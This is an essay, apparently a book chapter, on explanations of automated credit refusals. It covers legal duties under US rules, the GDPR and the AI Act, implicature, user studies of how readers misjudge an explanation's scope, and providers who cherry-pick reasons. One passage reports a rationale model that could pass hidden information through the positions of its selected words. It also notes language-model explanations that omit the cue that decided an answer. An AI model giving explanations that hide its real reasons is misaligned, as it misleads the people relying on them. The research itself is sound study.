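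- These factors have the largest Shapley values. This is true.
- Improving them would lower the score more than improving any other two. This is false, because improving utilization and delinquency would do better.
- They were enough for a refusal by themselves. This is also false, since they add up to only 5.5.

Shanklin and colleagues show that existing faithfulness tests differ in just this way. They rewrite eight of them, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, in a common form with three parts: which changed inputs to try, what the model should do if the explanation is right, and how to combine the results.

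All eight tests check a claim about the model against the model's own scores, so different meanings of faithfulness do not explain the disagreement well. Differences in measurement error do not explain it well either, because each test defines a different quantity, and better measurement would not make their results agree. An organisation therefore has to justify its choice of test by what the explanation is for. This argument covers only tests that change the model's inputs and leave the model fixed, and only explanations that score or select features.

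A credit notice should therefore compare the applicant with someone near the approval line, because it explains why the lender refused an applicant it could have approved. The first of the CFPB's methods supports this, and so does the aim of showing applicants where they fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers' method allows such a comparison, but their illustration uses a stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. A lender using that profile might report a weakness that most successful applicants share.

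The regulation doesn't settle how to treat joint effects. Dividing them avoids counting the same 4 points twice, but a lender that wants to direct applicants to their most consequential problems would list different reasons. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a replacement rule, but they conclude that a lender using Shapley values has to explain why dividing joint effects should take priority.

Their argument is convincing for bare lists of factors, but a lender can avoid some of the problem by giving a more specific reason. "With lower utilization, you would have been approved" is either true or false of the model under any test of faithfulness. Before sending its list, the lender can also check whether improving any omitted factor alone would have reversed the refusal. If so, that factor is almost certainly a principal reason. With 20 factors, this takes at most 20 more runs of the model,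 and checking every pair for shared penalties takes 190. Neither check would choose the best four reasons, but together they would catch both failures described above.

### What European law asks for

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right of access to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22, 2025).

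The dispute began when a mobile phone operator refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because CK had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case. A summary of the scoring logic is of little use to someone who has been refused if it would lead anyone to expect approval.

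The Court held that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The agency has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that shows which personal data it used and how. The Court suggested that one suitable way to do this might be to tell the person how far the result would have changed with different data. The agency doesn't have to hand over its algorithm, and a complicated formula would not satisfy the duty.

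That suggestion would have helped the applicant in the Shanklin example by showing that a different utilization figure would lower the score by 4. It would not help where either of two factors triggers the same penalty, unless the agency also varied them together. Because it is only a suggestion, an agency could choose another form of explanation.

European law handles trade secrets more carefully than the US rules on notices do. According to the CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss summary of the ruling, a company may still have to give secret business information to a data protection authority or court, which then weighs the interests on each side. An outsider can therefore examine what the company wants to leave out. Under the US rules, the applicant normally sees only the lender's selection. However, US applicants receive their reasons, or notice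 of their right to them, without first having to invoke a right of access.

The EU's AI Act adds a right that is closer to the American one. Article 86 covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The person affected can ask the organisation for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's "main elements".

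This should cover cases in which an employee makes the final decision with a model's help. Asking about the system's role also helps, because a list of main elements might otherwise mix the model's reasons with the employee's. But the Act does not define "main elements" or give a method for selecting them. A bank could list the largest contributions, the factors whose improvement would have changed the result, or the grounds its employee found most persuasive, and could defend any of these choices.

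Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 would have taken effect on August 2, 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Because Article 86 covers only those systems, it is unclear how fully its right to an explanation can operate before those duties apply. Until that is clear, a refused applicant in the EU has a stronger legal basis for requesting an explanation under the GDPR than under the Act.

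## How a true but partial explanation misleads its reader

A bank can accurately describe the "main elements" of a refusal, as the AI Act requires, and still give the applicant a false idea of why it refused. Legal duties mostly concern what an organisation writes, but whether a notice misleads also depends on what the reader infers from it.

### Lies, misleading truths and harmless omissions

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) says that, on the most widely accepted definition, someone lies by stating what they don't believe, intending another person to believe it. The lender lies if it gives a short time in the current job as its reason, knowing that its model ignores employment. If its software invented that reason and the lender believes it, the notice is false but nobody has lied.

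A true statement can do similar damage. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her answer, which philosophers call a palter, is true, but she went on a date with him the night before.

*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) explains how a palter works. People in conversation expect each other to cooperate, which includes giving as much information as the exchange requires and staying relevant. If a remark seems to fall short, hearers work out what the speaker must think for it to make sense. John assumes that Mary's answer is relevant to his question, so he concludes that Valentino was too ill to see her. Grice calls a conclusion conveyed this way an implicature.

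The effect of leaving information out depends on whether the hearer notices. Grice imagines a teacher whose reference for a philosophy job praises only the student's English and regular attendance. The employer knows that the teacher could have said more, and so infers what the teacher left out, that the student is bad at philosophy. But Grice says that someone who quietly gives less information than expected is liable to mislead. Refused applicants usually face this second kind of omission, because they don't know what other factors the model uses and can't see that anything is missing.

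Other omissions are harmless. A loan applicant who believes the change of address made no difference is slightly wrong about the score but right about the result. An applicant who believed the same about the short credit history would be wrong about the result too.

### The argument from implied completeness

The lender's notice names only the debt and the missed payment. The argument that it misleads goes like this:

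1. People who ask why something happened take the answer to give everything that mattered.
2. They therefore infer that anything the answer leaves out did not matter.
3. At least one factor that the answer leaves out did matter.
4. So they end up with a false belief, even if every statement in the answer is true.

"Mattered" needs to mean the same thing throughout, and "would have changed the result" is a more useful meaning than "had any influence". Under the second meaning, almost every short explanation would count as misleading, including one that omits only the change of address. The credit history mattered in the first sense, and a false belief about it can harm applicants. If they think it made no difference, they have no reason to check whether the credit file is missing an old account.

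The first step is the easiest to dispute. The linguists Moyer and Syrett (2018) point out that "Mary knows where to find coffee" can mean that she knows every relevant place or just one of them. Someone who wants a coffee needs only one. Similarly, an applicant who wants one thing to work on may accept a single reason and infer nothing about the others, though an applicant who wants to check the decision for mistakes needs every reason that changed it. The linguist Xiang holds that most questions with words like "who" and "what" allow only exhaustive answers. That makes the first step plausible, but it doesn't show how people read a refusal letter.

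Listeners also draw conclusions from a speaker's choice of cause. According to *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), speakers prefer to cite the abnormal cause when an event required both of two causes, and the normal one when either was enough. Listeners who know which cause is normal can therefore work out whether the event required both. A program that prints the largest contributions doesn't select causes this way, so a reader who makes the same inference from its output may well be wrong.

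### Three versions of the same notice

If the lender lists the debt and the missed payment without a heading, an applicant who reasons as above will conclude that nothing else changed the result. They may also assume, wrongly, that these two reasons were enough for a refusal.

A heading such as "main reasons" helps a little, because it indicates that there were lesser reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains that a speaker can cancel an implication by adding a disclaimer, and "main" partly does this. But the applicant will probably assume that the lesser reasons were too small to change the result. The heading may even encourage this assumption, because it suggests that someone weighed all the reasons and found the rest minor.

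The lender could instead write: "These two factors contributed 5.5 of your 9 points. Three others contributed 3.5. We approve applicants who score 7 or less." The applicant can work out that the listed reasons were not enough for a denial on their own and that the omitted ones made a difference. This is close to what Grice calls opting out, where a speaker makes plain that they won't say more. This notice may annoy the applicant, but it doesn't let them assume the list is complete.

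Even this version doesn't tell the applicant whether any single omitted factor was decisive. The 3.5 points could include a credit history worth 2, which would have been decisive, or come from three factors worth just under 1.2 each, none of which would have changed the result alone. If the lender had left out the limit and said only that its reasons covered 61% of the score, the applicant couldn't have told whether the omitted factors, even together, changed the result.

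### When software makes the selection

Many philosophers, though not all, think deception has to be intentional. They use "mislead" for causing a false belief, whether intentionally or not. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis, so she has misled him by accident. A scoring program that prints the two largest factors has no intentions about what the applicant will believe, so at most it misleads the applicant unintentionally.

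Grice's theory doesn't strictly cover such a program either, because an implicature requires a speaker who expects the hearer to work it out. But readers can make the inference without such a speaker. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, review evidence that people tend to interpret AI systems as if they had human-like minds. Even computer-science students on AI courses did this, and the effect was stronger when the explanation was in ordinary language. An applicant may therefore read an automated letter much as they would read one from a loan officer.

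Intent affects how much we should blame someone for a misleading notice, but it makes little difference to the applicant, who will overlook the credit history either way. It also makes little difference to someone reading a language model's explanation that leaves out a cue that decided its answer. If the lender learns that applicants draw a false conclusion from its notices and keeps sending them unchanged, it can no longer excuse itself by pointing to the program's lack of intent. It is responsible for that choice, even if it never picked the reasons to suit itself.

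### Whether readers allow for a summary

One objection is that people know a summary leaves things out. Nobody thinks a two-line film review covers the whole film, so applicants may also suspend judgment about whatever a short notice omits. If they do, the second step of the argument fails.

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) tested something close to this with 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw accurate explanations of medical risk predictions, including a chart of how one person's prediction would change with two of the model's seven biomarkers. When the chart contained the answer to a question, 85% answered correctly. Participants also had to judge the statement that those two biomarkers were the most influential of the seven, which the chart couldn't show. Fewer than 39% chose the correct answer,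 "cannot infer from the explanation". Most participants therefore didn't suspend judgment, but some may have judged the statement false, so we can't tell how many thought the missing biomarkers mattered less. Across the study, people who misread an explanation's limits were more confident than those who recognised them.

In September 2026, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, examined how such mistakes arise. They were interested in an explanation's scope, which is the set of questions that it contains enough information to answer. They trained a small neural network to score applications for a higher credit card limit, and interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning. Each interviewee saw three explanations for an applicant called Alex, who had scored 31:

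- **Feature importance** showed how far each feature's current value had raised or lowered the score.
- **A counterfactual explanation** showed the smallest changes that would produce a better score.
- **Response curves** showed how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

The interviewees had to say which features had the biggest impact, whether a given feature had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what Alex could change to score 50. None of the explanations gave enough information to answer all four questions. The interviewees generally read the information they were given correctly, but they rarely concluded that an answer was missing. Instead, they made assumptions about how the explanation worked and inferred an answer from them.

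For example, all nine tried to rank the features using the response curves. One said that the on-time payment rate had affected the result most because it had "the steepest curve". But a steep curve shows only that changing the payment rate would change the score a lot. If Alex's rate was typical, it might have barely raised or lowered the score compared with other applicants. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in the counterfactual explanation were the most important ones. Four assumed that the feature importance chart showed which way to change a feature. Someone reading a credit notice that gives "number of accounts" as a reason could make this last mistake too.

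### Why more information did not correct them

The researchers then showed the interviewees all three explanations together. Between them, these could answer every question, but they didn't reliably correct the mistakes. Interviewees often settled on the explanation they found most intuitive and used the others to confirm what they already thought. One had decided the number of loans helped Alex because it was at the peak of its curve. When the counterfactual explanation didn't list the number of loans among the changes Alex needed, the interviewee took this as further support. Another found the feature importance chart confusing and ignored it.

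A chatbot that answered questions with a suitable explanation didn't reliably help. One interviewee read the feature importance chart and still believed the counterfactual explanation had identified the important features.

The new information was correct, but it didn't show people what was wrong with their earlier inference. Similarly, the loan applicant might conclude from the notice that their credit history made no difference. If a second letter explains that a longer history would have secured the loan, they might take this as a separate suggestion for next time and not as a correction of the first letter. Xuan and colleagues cite research on learning which found that people revise a misconception more readily when a text identifies it, explains why it is wrong and supplies the right answer. Giving people only the correct information, or only telling them they are wrong, works less well.

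### Testing a statement of limits

The researchers built a second chatbot on this principle and tested it on 316 people, in six groups of 51 to 54. Half the groups saw feature importance charts and half saw response curves. For each type of explanation, one group got only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. Another group could question a chatbot that answered from the explanation where possible and otherwise said why the question couldn't be answered from it. The third group's chatbot did the same, but also supplied a second explanation that addressed the question, if one was available.

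Participants practised on two sample applicants, and those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each. They then answered ten questions about two new applicants, using only the original type of explanation. This explanation gave enough information to answer four of the questions. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation", and the table shows how often participants chose it.

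| | Explanation alone | Limits stated | Limits stated and second explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Response curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The differences within each row were all statistically significant. The first column is strong evidence against the objection, because every question included "Cannot tell" as an option, and people who had only the explanation still failed to choose it more than two-thirds of the time.

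The chatbots might simply have taught people to choose "cannot tell" more often, but then accuracy on the answerable questions should have fallen. With feature importance it rose from 67.6% to 79.2% when the chatbot stated the limits, and was 80.4% when it also added a second explanation. (The paper's figures for overall accuracy don't quite match this breakdown. For people who saw only feature importance, the breakdown implies 44.3%, and the paper gives 49.3%.)

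Practice may account for some of the improvement, because people with a chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study and the others about 10. Practice is less likely to explain the difference between the two chatbots, because people used them for similar lengths of time. The second explanation wasn't available during the test, so it must have helped people understand the limits of the first. The researchers suggest that the contrast made those limits clearer.

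The experiment had no group that received a second explanation without a statement of limits, so the evidence that extra information fails on its own comes from the nine interviews. The experiment also didn't test the exact inference in the argument, that an omitted factor made no difference, though the biomarker question from 2023 comes closer to testing it.

### From one case to the whole model

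Readers also extend an explanation of one decision to other decisions. When the interviewees had to predict a second applicant's score, all nine assumed that the trends in Alex's curves would apply. That assumption would be reasonable for the points system in the loan example, because a missed payment adds 2.5 points to anyone's score. But in a neural network, the effect of a missed payment can depend on everything else in the file. The explanation may look the same in both cases, so an applicant can't tell which kind of model is being used.

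Mittelstadt and colleagues warned that most methods for explaining AI produce explanations that are "locally reliable but globally misleading". They adapt an example of Miller's in which someone identifies an insect as a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If the insect has three wings, it is probably a bee that has lost one, but if it has two, it may be a fly. Someone who tested only the loss of one wing would report that the number of wings made no difference. That is true for the loss of one wing, but losing two could change the identification.

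Mittelstadt and colleagues are also concerned that a good explanation of one decision does not show that the whole model is acceptable. If an organ-allocation algorithm penalises drivers of red sports cars, a patient who drives a blue hatchback could receive a complete and accurate account of their own result without learning about the penalty. They think anyone who receives an approximation of a model should also learn which cases it covers and why the organisation chose those cases.

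Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful if the reader's resulting picture of the system doesn't conflict with what the system does in further cases. The lender's notice fails this test when the applicant hears that the sister got the loan despite the same debts and missed payment. Jacovi and colleagues don't treat such a conflict as final, because the applicant can ask about it and revise their understanding. But few applicants will hear about a case like the sister's that would prompt them to ask.

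### The story that readers attach to an explanation

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that an accurate explanation of what a model did is not enough if readers infer a different causal story from it. They examine systems in which one component selects words from a text and another classifies the text using only those words. Researchers usually consider the selected words a faithful explanation, since the second component received nothing else.

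In one hypothetical example, a reviewer enjoyed a film about the history of Iran and was disappointed only that it was so short. The system's first component has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it settles on "negative" and passes on only the word "disappointed". From that word, the second component also concludes "negative". A reader would think that the system had misunderstood the reviewer's disappointment, when it had actually classified the review as negative because of the word "Iran".

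Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether the selection could carry hidden information. On a set of film reviews, they tried to predict one such system's answers using only the positions of the selected words. They succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't prove that the system used the positions, but nothing in its design prevented it from doing so.

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two ways to read highlighted words. A reader may take them as a summary that contains everything the system needed to decide, or as evidence that someone picked afterwards to support a decision based on the whole text. They recommend building systems that fit the second reading. Such a system decides using the full text, selects some words, and then checks that those words alone lead to the same decision.

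The lender's notice would fail that check, because its two reasons alone would not have led to a refusal. It would pass if it also included the credit history. But a list can pass and still leave out a lot. A list of five of the grant's nine criteria would pass, and an applicant who took it for a summary would think the other four hadn't counted. Jacovi and Goldberg assume that designers can't control the story readers attach to an explanation, and so must fit the system to the story. The 2026 experiment suggests designers have some control over that story, since stating an explanation's limits changed what people took from the explanation.

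### What a notice should say about its omissions

A general warning that the notice is only a summary is unlikely to help much, because it doesn't identify the conclusion the reader should avoid. In the 2026 experiment, even the people without a chatbot had a note describing what their explanation showed, and they still missed most of its limits.

Xuan and colleagues advise against listing every limit at once, since readers would have to work out which ones were relevant. Their chatbot states a limit only when someone asks a question that goes beyond it. A printed notice can't do this, so the lender has to anticipate the question. For feature importance, the most common question outside the explanation's scope was what the applicant should change. The loan applicant's notice could say:

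"Your debt, your missed payment and your short credit history each made the difference between approval and refusal. Two smaller factors also counted against you, but we would have refused your application even without them. This list does not show how much you would need to improve, or how we would assess someone else. You can ask us for the full list of factors and for changes that would lead to approval."

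The first two sentences prevent the false belief about the credit history and show that the smaller factors didn't decide the result. The third addresses the two mistakes that the interviewees made most readily, about advice and other applicants. The last tells the reader how to get the missing answer, which made a large difference in the experiment.

Stating limits has a drawback for the organisation. People who saw a feature importance chart rated it as less detailed when the chatbot stated only the chart's limits, but not when it also gave a second explanation. The lower rating was arguably fair, because the chart lacked the information they wanted.

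Nobody has shown that a few sentences in a letter would work as well as a chatbot. Participants in the most successful groups spent about seven minutes asking questions, and still wrongly answered more than a third of the questions that they couldn't settle from their explanation. The lender should therefore list any omitted factor that it knows would have changed the result, instead of relying on a warning that the list is incomplete.

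## The power of whoever selects the reasons

A lender will write an informative notice only if it wants applicants to understand the decision, and sometimes it has reasons not to want that. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) examines what happens when the organisation that makes a decision also chooses which reasons to disclose. The paper studies "feature-highlighting explanations", which name a few of the model's features and withhold the others. The term covers counterfactual explanations and the principal reasons that US lenders must state.

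### Four assumptions about useful advice

People who expect such explanations to be useful usually make four assumptions, according to Barocas and colleagues:

1. Each change in a feature corresponds to something the person can do.
2. The training data alone can show how a change in one feature compares in size with a change in another.
3. The features matter only for this decision, and not elsewhere in the person's life.
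4. The model stays the same over time, responds to each feature in one direction only, and has just two possible outcomes.

For example, a rejected loan applicant might hear that a higher income would have secured the loan, and change jobs to earn more. If the lender's model also counts length of employment, which the explanation didn't mention, changing jobs could hurt the next application.

For example, suppose a lender gives one point for each £1,000 of income and five for each year in the current job, and approves anyone with 60 points. An applicant who earns £40,000 and has been in her job for three years has 55. The lender truthfully tells her in writing that she would have got the loan with £5,000 more income. She moves to a job that pays £48,000, applies again on her first day and scores only 48. If she had stayed in her old job for another six months, a raise of £2,500 would have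 been enough.

The lender's statement was true if everything else stayed the same, but a person can rarely change one feature alone. She might have taken the new job anyway, perhaps for its health insurance. In that case, following advice to keep her old job would have helped with the loan but meant giving up something more important.

The second assumption matters because software that looks for the smallest change has to compare money with time. Barocas and colleagues imagine two lenders. In one lender's data, $5,000 of income is equivalent to a year in the job, and in the other's, $10,000 is. If an applicant could qualify with either $7,000 more income or one more year in the job, the first lender would recommend waiting and the second would recommend earning more. Neither comparison considers which change the applicant would find easier.

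The fourth assumption can fail in several ways. Lenders retrain their models, so good advice can go out of date while someone is following it. A model may also score people with two to four years in a job higher than those with five or more, so an applicant who follows advice to stay longer could overshoot. Lenders also set interest rates, so someone who learns how to qualify for an expensive loan may not realise that a different change would have qualified them for a cheap one.

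### What helpful advice can hide

A lender that explains a refusal by naming whatever is easiest to change can conceal that its decision depended on something the applicant can't change, such as race. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) give a fictional case in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. Bob refuses Alice a loan based on his model's output, and tells her that she would have got it with up to €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and succeeds. Bob didn't tell her that she would also have got the loan the first time if she had been a man.

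Both statements are true, and Bob's was more practical. He chose it to hide the model's use of gender, but a well-meaning lender could also hide it by offering only changes that applicants can make. Gender would then never appear in an explanation, however much it influenced the decisions.

Barocas and colleagues connect this to a difference in purpose. Counterfactual explanations mainly help people get a better result next time. Principal reasons are closer to a justification, which applicants deserve whether or not they can act on it. For that purpose, it may be best to name the features that are hardest to change. Advice about easy changes can also lead people to believe that the refusal was within their control. A lender that gives only such advice therefore helps applicants reapply while making it harder for them to sue.

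### Three tensions

Barocas and colleagues think three tensions will remain even if the methods improve.

Explanations are supposed to help people run their own lives, but a lender that discloses only a few features acts paternalistically, because it has to decide what would be good for each applicant. To decide well, it would need to know about their health, family and plans, which would seriously invade their privacy. People give lawyers this kind of information without feeling that they have lost control, but lenders, unlike lawyers, have no legal duty to act in their clients' interests.

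Partial disclosure also gives the decision maker a new kind of power. When a lender explains how to qualify for a loan, it has to assume some interest rate. It could ask the applicant which rate to assume, choose the rate it considers suitable, or choose the one that earns it the most.

A lender would have less control over what applicants learn if it offered more explanations or let them test changes to their applications. But someone with enough answers could reconstruct the lender's model, so firms that want to protect their models are unlikely to allow much exploration.

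### The argument about power

The claim about power is the most important of these for selective explanation, and it depends on four premises:

1. Several accurate explanations of the same decision exist.
2. The provider chooses among them.
3. The provider's interests differ from the recipient's.
4. The recipient can't detect how the provider chose.

If all four hold, a provider can serve itself at the recipient's expense without saying anything false or getting caught.

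### How many accurate explanations there are

The grant with 126 minimal sets of reasons showed that even a simple rule can have many accurate explanations. Learned models have them too. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, describe a refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. Nine of ten counterfactual methods each produced a different explanation for the refusal, and the tenth found none. One explanation changed only the entry for the applicant's bank account, another changed only their other investments, and a third changed all 14 features, including age and sex.

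In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 features. They also compared four feature attribution methods on one person's predicted income. SHAP gave a lot of weight to age, while another gave the most weight to capital gains. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues (2024) report that practitioners often resolve such disagreements with ad hoc rules of thumb.

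Sarpong and Commey think much of this disagreement is unsurprising, because the methods calculate different quantities. They would call a method unstable only if it ranked the features differently when rerun with the same settings. This is a fair defence of the methods, but it strengthens the argument about power, because if two methods accurately measure different quantities, the lender can choose between two accurate explanations.

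The choice of model also affects which reasons an explanation gives. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models on 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictions could have substantially different attributions. Attributions mostly agreed between models of the same type, but agreed much less between tree-based and linear models. In Bordt and colleagues' German credit experiment, fewer than half of the counterfactual explanations that worked for one model also worked for another. So a lender could end up with different reasons by switching to an equally accurate model, even if it always used the same explanation method.

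This freedom has limits. *GRANITE* (2026) describes a way to find regions of the data where attribution methods agree, and a lender would gain little by switching methods for applicants in those regions. Whether a particular change would have reversed a decision also has a definite answer, even for a complicated model. Bordt and colleagues therefore go a little far when they say that such a model has no unique true reason for its decision, though their claim seems right about which feature was "most important".

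### Who chooses, and what they want

Providers have plenty of room to choose which reasons to present. According to Bordt and colleagues, they control the explanation method, its settings, the model itself and often the reference data that the method uses for comparison. The law narrows these choices only slightly, since US regulators accept at least two ways to pick principal reasons. But providers don't always use this freedom deliberately. A small lender may buy software and print whatever reasons the default settings produce. That selection is arbitrary but not self-serving, unless the vendor had interests of its own.

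Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones, where the interests of those giving and receiving an explanation differ. Engineers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation, and so does a company developing a skin-cancer detector with doctors. But a bank that has refused someone a loan has a reason to give an explanation that the applicant can't use against it. Reputation protects applicants less than it protects people who deal with each other regularly, because most applicants receive one letter and never find out whether it was a fair account.

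Goethals and colleagues group the provider's possible motives into avoiding liability, promoting its beliefs and making money. In one of their scenarios, a model treats two groups equally, but the provider gives applicants from the group it prefers easy suggestions, such as borrowing slightly less, and tells the others to double their income. Testing only the model would not reveal this unequal treatment.

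Still, lenders and applicants share some interests. A lender makes money from borrowers who repay, so it benefits if a refused applicant pays off some debt and comes back. Their interests conflict most when an honest explanation could lead to a lawsuit or a different one would be more profitable.

### Selling the space beside an explanation

Explanation-based advertising would make some explanations more profitable than others. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* (Greene, Martens and colleagues, 2023) proposes a platform on which advertisers bid to appear next to an explanation. A rejected job applicant might read that knowing the programming language Python would have got them an interview, and see an advertisement for a Python course. The researchers see benefits, because the income could persuade more companies to offer explanations, but they also examine how the platform could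 go wrong.

In their example, a company's model rejects Sally for an interview, and its software finds five changes that would each have got her one:

- getting an MBA from a top business school
- learning Python
- gaining three more years of work experience
- learning German and gaining one more year of experience
- being three years older

Python is probably the easiest option for Sally. But if business schools pay more for advertisements, the company has a reason to recommend the MBA, which would take far more of her time and money. The last item is useless as career advice, and no advertiser has an obvious reason to pay for it, but it shows that the model used her age, which she would want to know if she suspected discrimination.

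Greene and colleagues simulated this incentive on credit data. They assumed that advertisers would pay ten times as much per click for four of the features, and set the software to prioritize explanations that contained them. At the scale of 75.5 million US credit card applications a year, this raised revenue by 110%, from $4.48 million to $9.45 million. Rejecting more applicants raised revenue by 229%, because the researchers assumed that rejected people click on more advertisements. The 229% figure ignores the profit lost on good customers.

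The percentages make the incentive look larger than it is. Revenue per application rises from about 6 cents to 12.5 cents, a small gain for the risk of annoying potential customers. Greene and colleagues also expect concern for reputation to restrain companies that want to stay in business. The tenfold price difference is an assumption, and the platform was only a proposal. The simulation is better evidence that a provider could easily steer explanations towards profitable features than that doing so would be worthwhile.

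### Whether anyone can tell

Recipients have almost no chance of detecting how the reasons were chosen, because they don't see the alternative explanations. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists cherry-picking among seven faults that can make explanations harmful. Experiments have also produced innocent-looking explanations for unfair models.

Hinns and colleagues asked whether an auditor could do better. They define an explanation as cherry-picked if another available explanation ranks higher under the provider's own rule. Bob had said he preferred explanations with the fewest changes, so he should have given Alice the one about gender.

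They then used a standard income dataset to test whether an auditor could detect a dishonest provider. The provider claimed to choose whichever explanation changed the fewest features, but secretly avoided explanations that involved sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor knew the full stated procedure and could rerun it. The auditor found no violations in the first ten cases, because many explanations tied for the fewest changes and the provider's choice was always among them. When the auditor checked 100 cases, eight broke the stated rule. When the provider instead claimed to choose the explanation closest to the person's real data, which produces fewer ties, ten cases were enough to detect the deception.

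General measures of quality did not help much either. In 25 of 100 comparisons, explanations that avoided sensitive features needed fewer changes on average than unrestricted ones. Random variation between runs was often larger than the effect of cherry-picking. An auditor also can't tell whether the provider looked at the options first and then announced whichever reasonable rule favoured the one it wanted.

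These results support the premise that recipients can't detect the choice of reasons, but they don't always need to be able to. Bordt and colleagues note that an examiner who can run the model on new inputs can find discrimination without the provider's explanations. Rerunning Alice's application with only her gender changed would reveal the discrimination in Bob's model. That test wouldn't help Sally if the model is acceptable and the company merely picked the most lucrative advice, because only examining how the company selected the advice could reveal what it did.

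The argument therefore shows that providers often have an opportunity to abuse their choice of reasons, especially when the applicant might have a legal claim. It doesn't show how often they do so, since Bob and Sally are fictional and the advertising revenue is simulated.

### The provider's side

Protecting trade secrets and preventing gaming are legitimate reasons for providers to control what they disclose. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that counterfactual explanations can reveal enough for a recipient to copy or game a proprietary model. Martens and colleagues give the example of a bank that discloses its income threshold by telling an applicant they needed an income above $3,000. Barocas and colleagues suggest that gaming is a version of the job-change problem, in which the applicant changes a feature in a different way from the one the lender had in mind.

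Long notices also burden applicants, not only lenders. Martens and colleagues describe an applicant who receives the 100 most important features when $200 more income would have changed the decision. A provider may even omit a reason for the sake of the public good, for example to avoid reinforcing a stereotype. Goethals and colleagues doubt that an unregulated company should make that judgment.

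These are good reasons not to disclose everything, but they don't justify choosing the self-serving selection over a fair one of the same length. Sally's employer reveals no more about its model by recommending Python than by recommending the MBA.

### Fixing the rule in advance

One remedy is to fix the selection rule before anyone sees the explanations, which removes the provider's freedom to choose. Hinns and colleagues recommend this over trying to catch cherry-picking afterwards. They want fields such as banking to have shared standards for model types and explanation methods, and they want any random settings fixed in advance. Goethals and colleagues want governments to agree on such standards and give the people affected a say. Until then, they would require providers to disclose their method and settings, which Barocas and colleagues also consider the minimum.

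A lender that writes its own rule can choose one that suits its interests and then follow it perfectly. Bob, for example, would have been consistent if his stated rule had been to offer only changes that applicants can make. It would be better for an outside regulator to write the rule, and the results on ties suggest that the rule should leave as few ties as possible.

A fixed rule for selecting reasons can't adapt to an applicant who needs the money this month or is about to change jobs. A badly chosen rule would also repeat the same omission in every letter. For lending, I would worry most about a rule that considers only what applicants can change, so a sensible standard would also require the lender to disclose any unchangeable feature that would have reversed the decision if it alone had been different.

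### Giving the recipient more choice

Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactual explanations instead of only the closest one. This gives the recipient part of the choice. If Sally saw all five of her options, she could pick Python for herself and ask why her age mattered.

But the provider still decides which explanations go on the list. With more than 100 available, as in the German credit data, a lender could offer four and leave out every one that involved gender. Each added explanation also makes the notice longer and reveals a little more of the model. A short list would work best with a fixed rule about what it must contain and a statement that other explanations exist.

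Interactive tools give applicants more control by letting them choose which changes to try. Some companies already offer such tools, such as Credit Karma's credit score simulator. The provider loses most of its control over selection if the tool includes every feature the model uses. People may still stop after a few attempts and miss the best option, so Barocas and colleagues suggest starting them off with several different explanations.

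How much this reveals depends on what the tool displays. If it showed the new score, the applicant with 9 risk points could learn the points for all five factors in five attempts by removing one factor at a time. If it showed only "approved" or "refused", the same attempts would show that the debt, the missed payment and the short credit history were each decisive, but not how many points each carried. Showing only the decision seems a reasonable compromise for a small system. An applicant could still find the exact threshold for a feature such as income by trying enough values, so a lender might also need to limit the number of attempts.

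### Letting an auditor see everything

A provider could disclose its model, data and explanation method to an independent auditor but not to the public. This would make abuse easier to detect without giving trade secrets to competitors or telling applicants how to game the score.

Bordt and colleagues are cautious about how much an auditor could achieve. Even with the source code and training data, nobody can say which of several accurate explanations is correct, or prove that a provider chose its model for the wrong reasons. Retraining and testing a system that a large team built also takes a lot of skilled work. They recommend that the auditor test the model directly and ignore the provider's explanations.

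That is good advice for finding discrimination, but an auditor should also look at the explanations if the concern is Sally's MBA or worse advice for one group. Comparing the explanations the provider sent to many applicants could reveal a pattern that isn't visible in any single letter. The main drawback, apart from the expense, is that the applicant still receives the same letter and has to rely on someone else to notice a problem.

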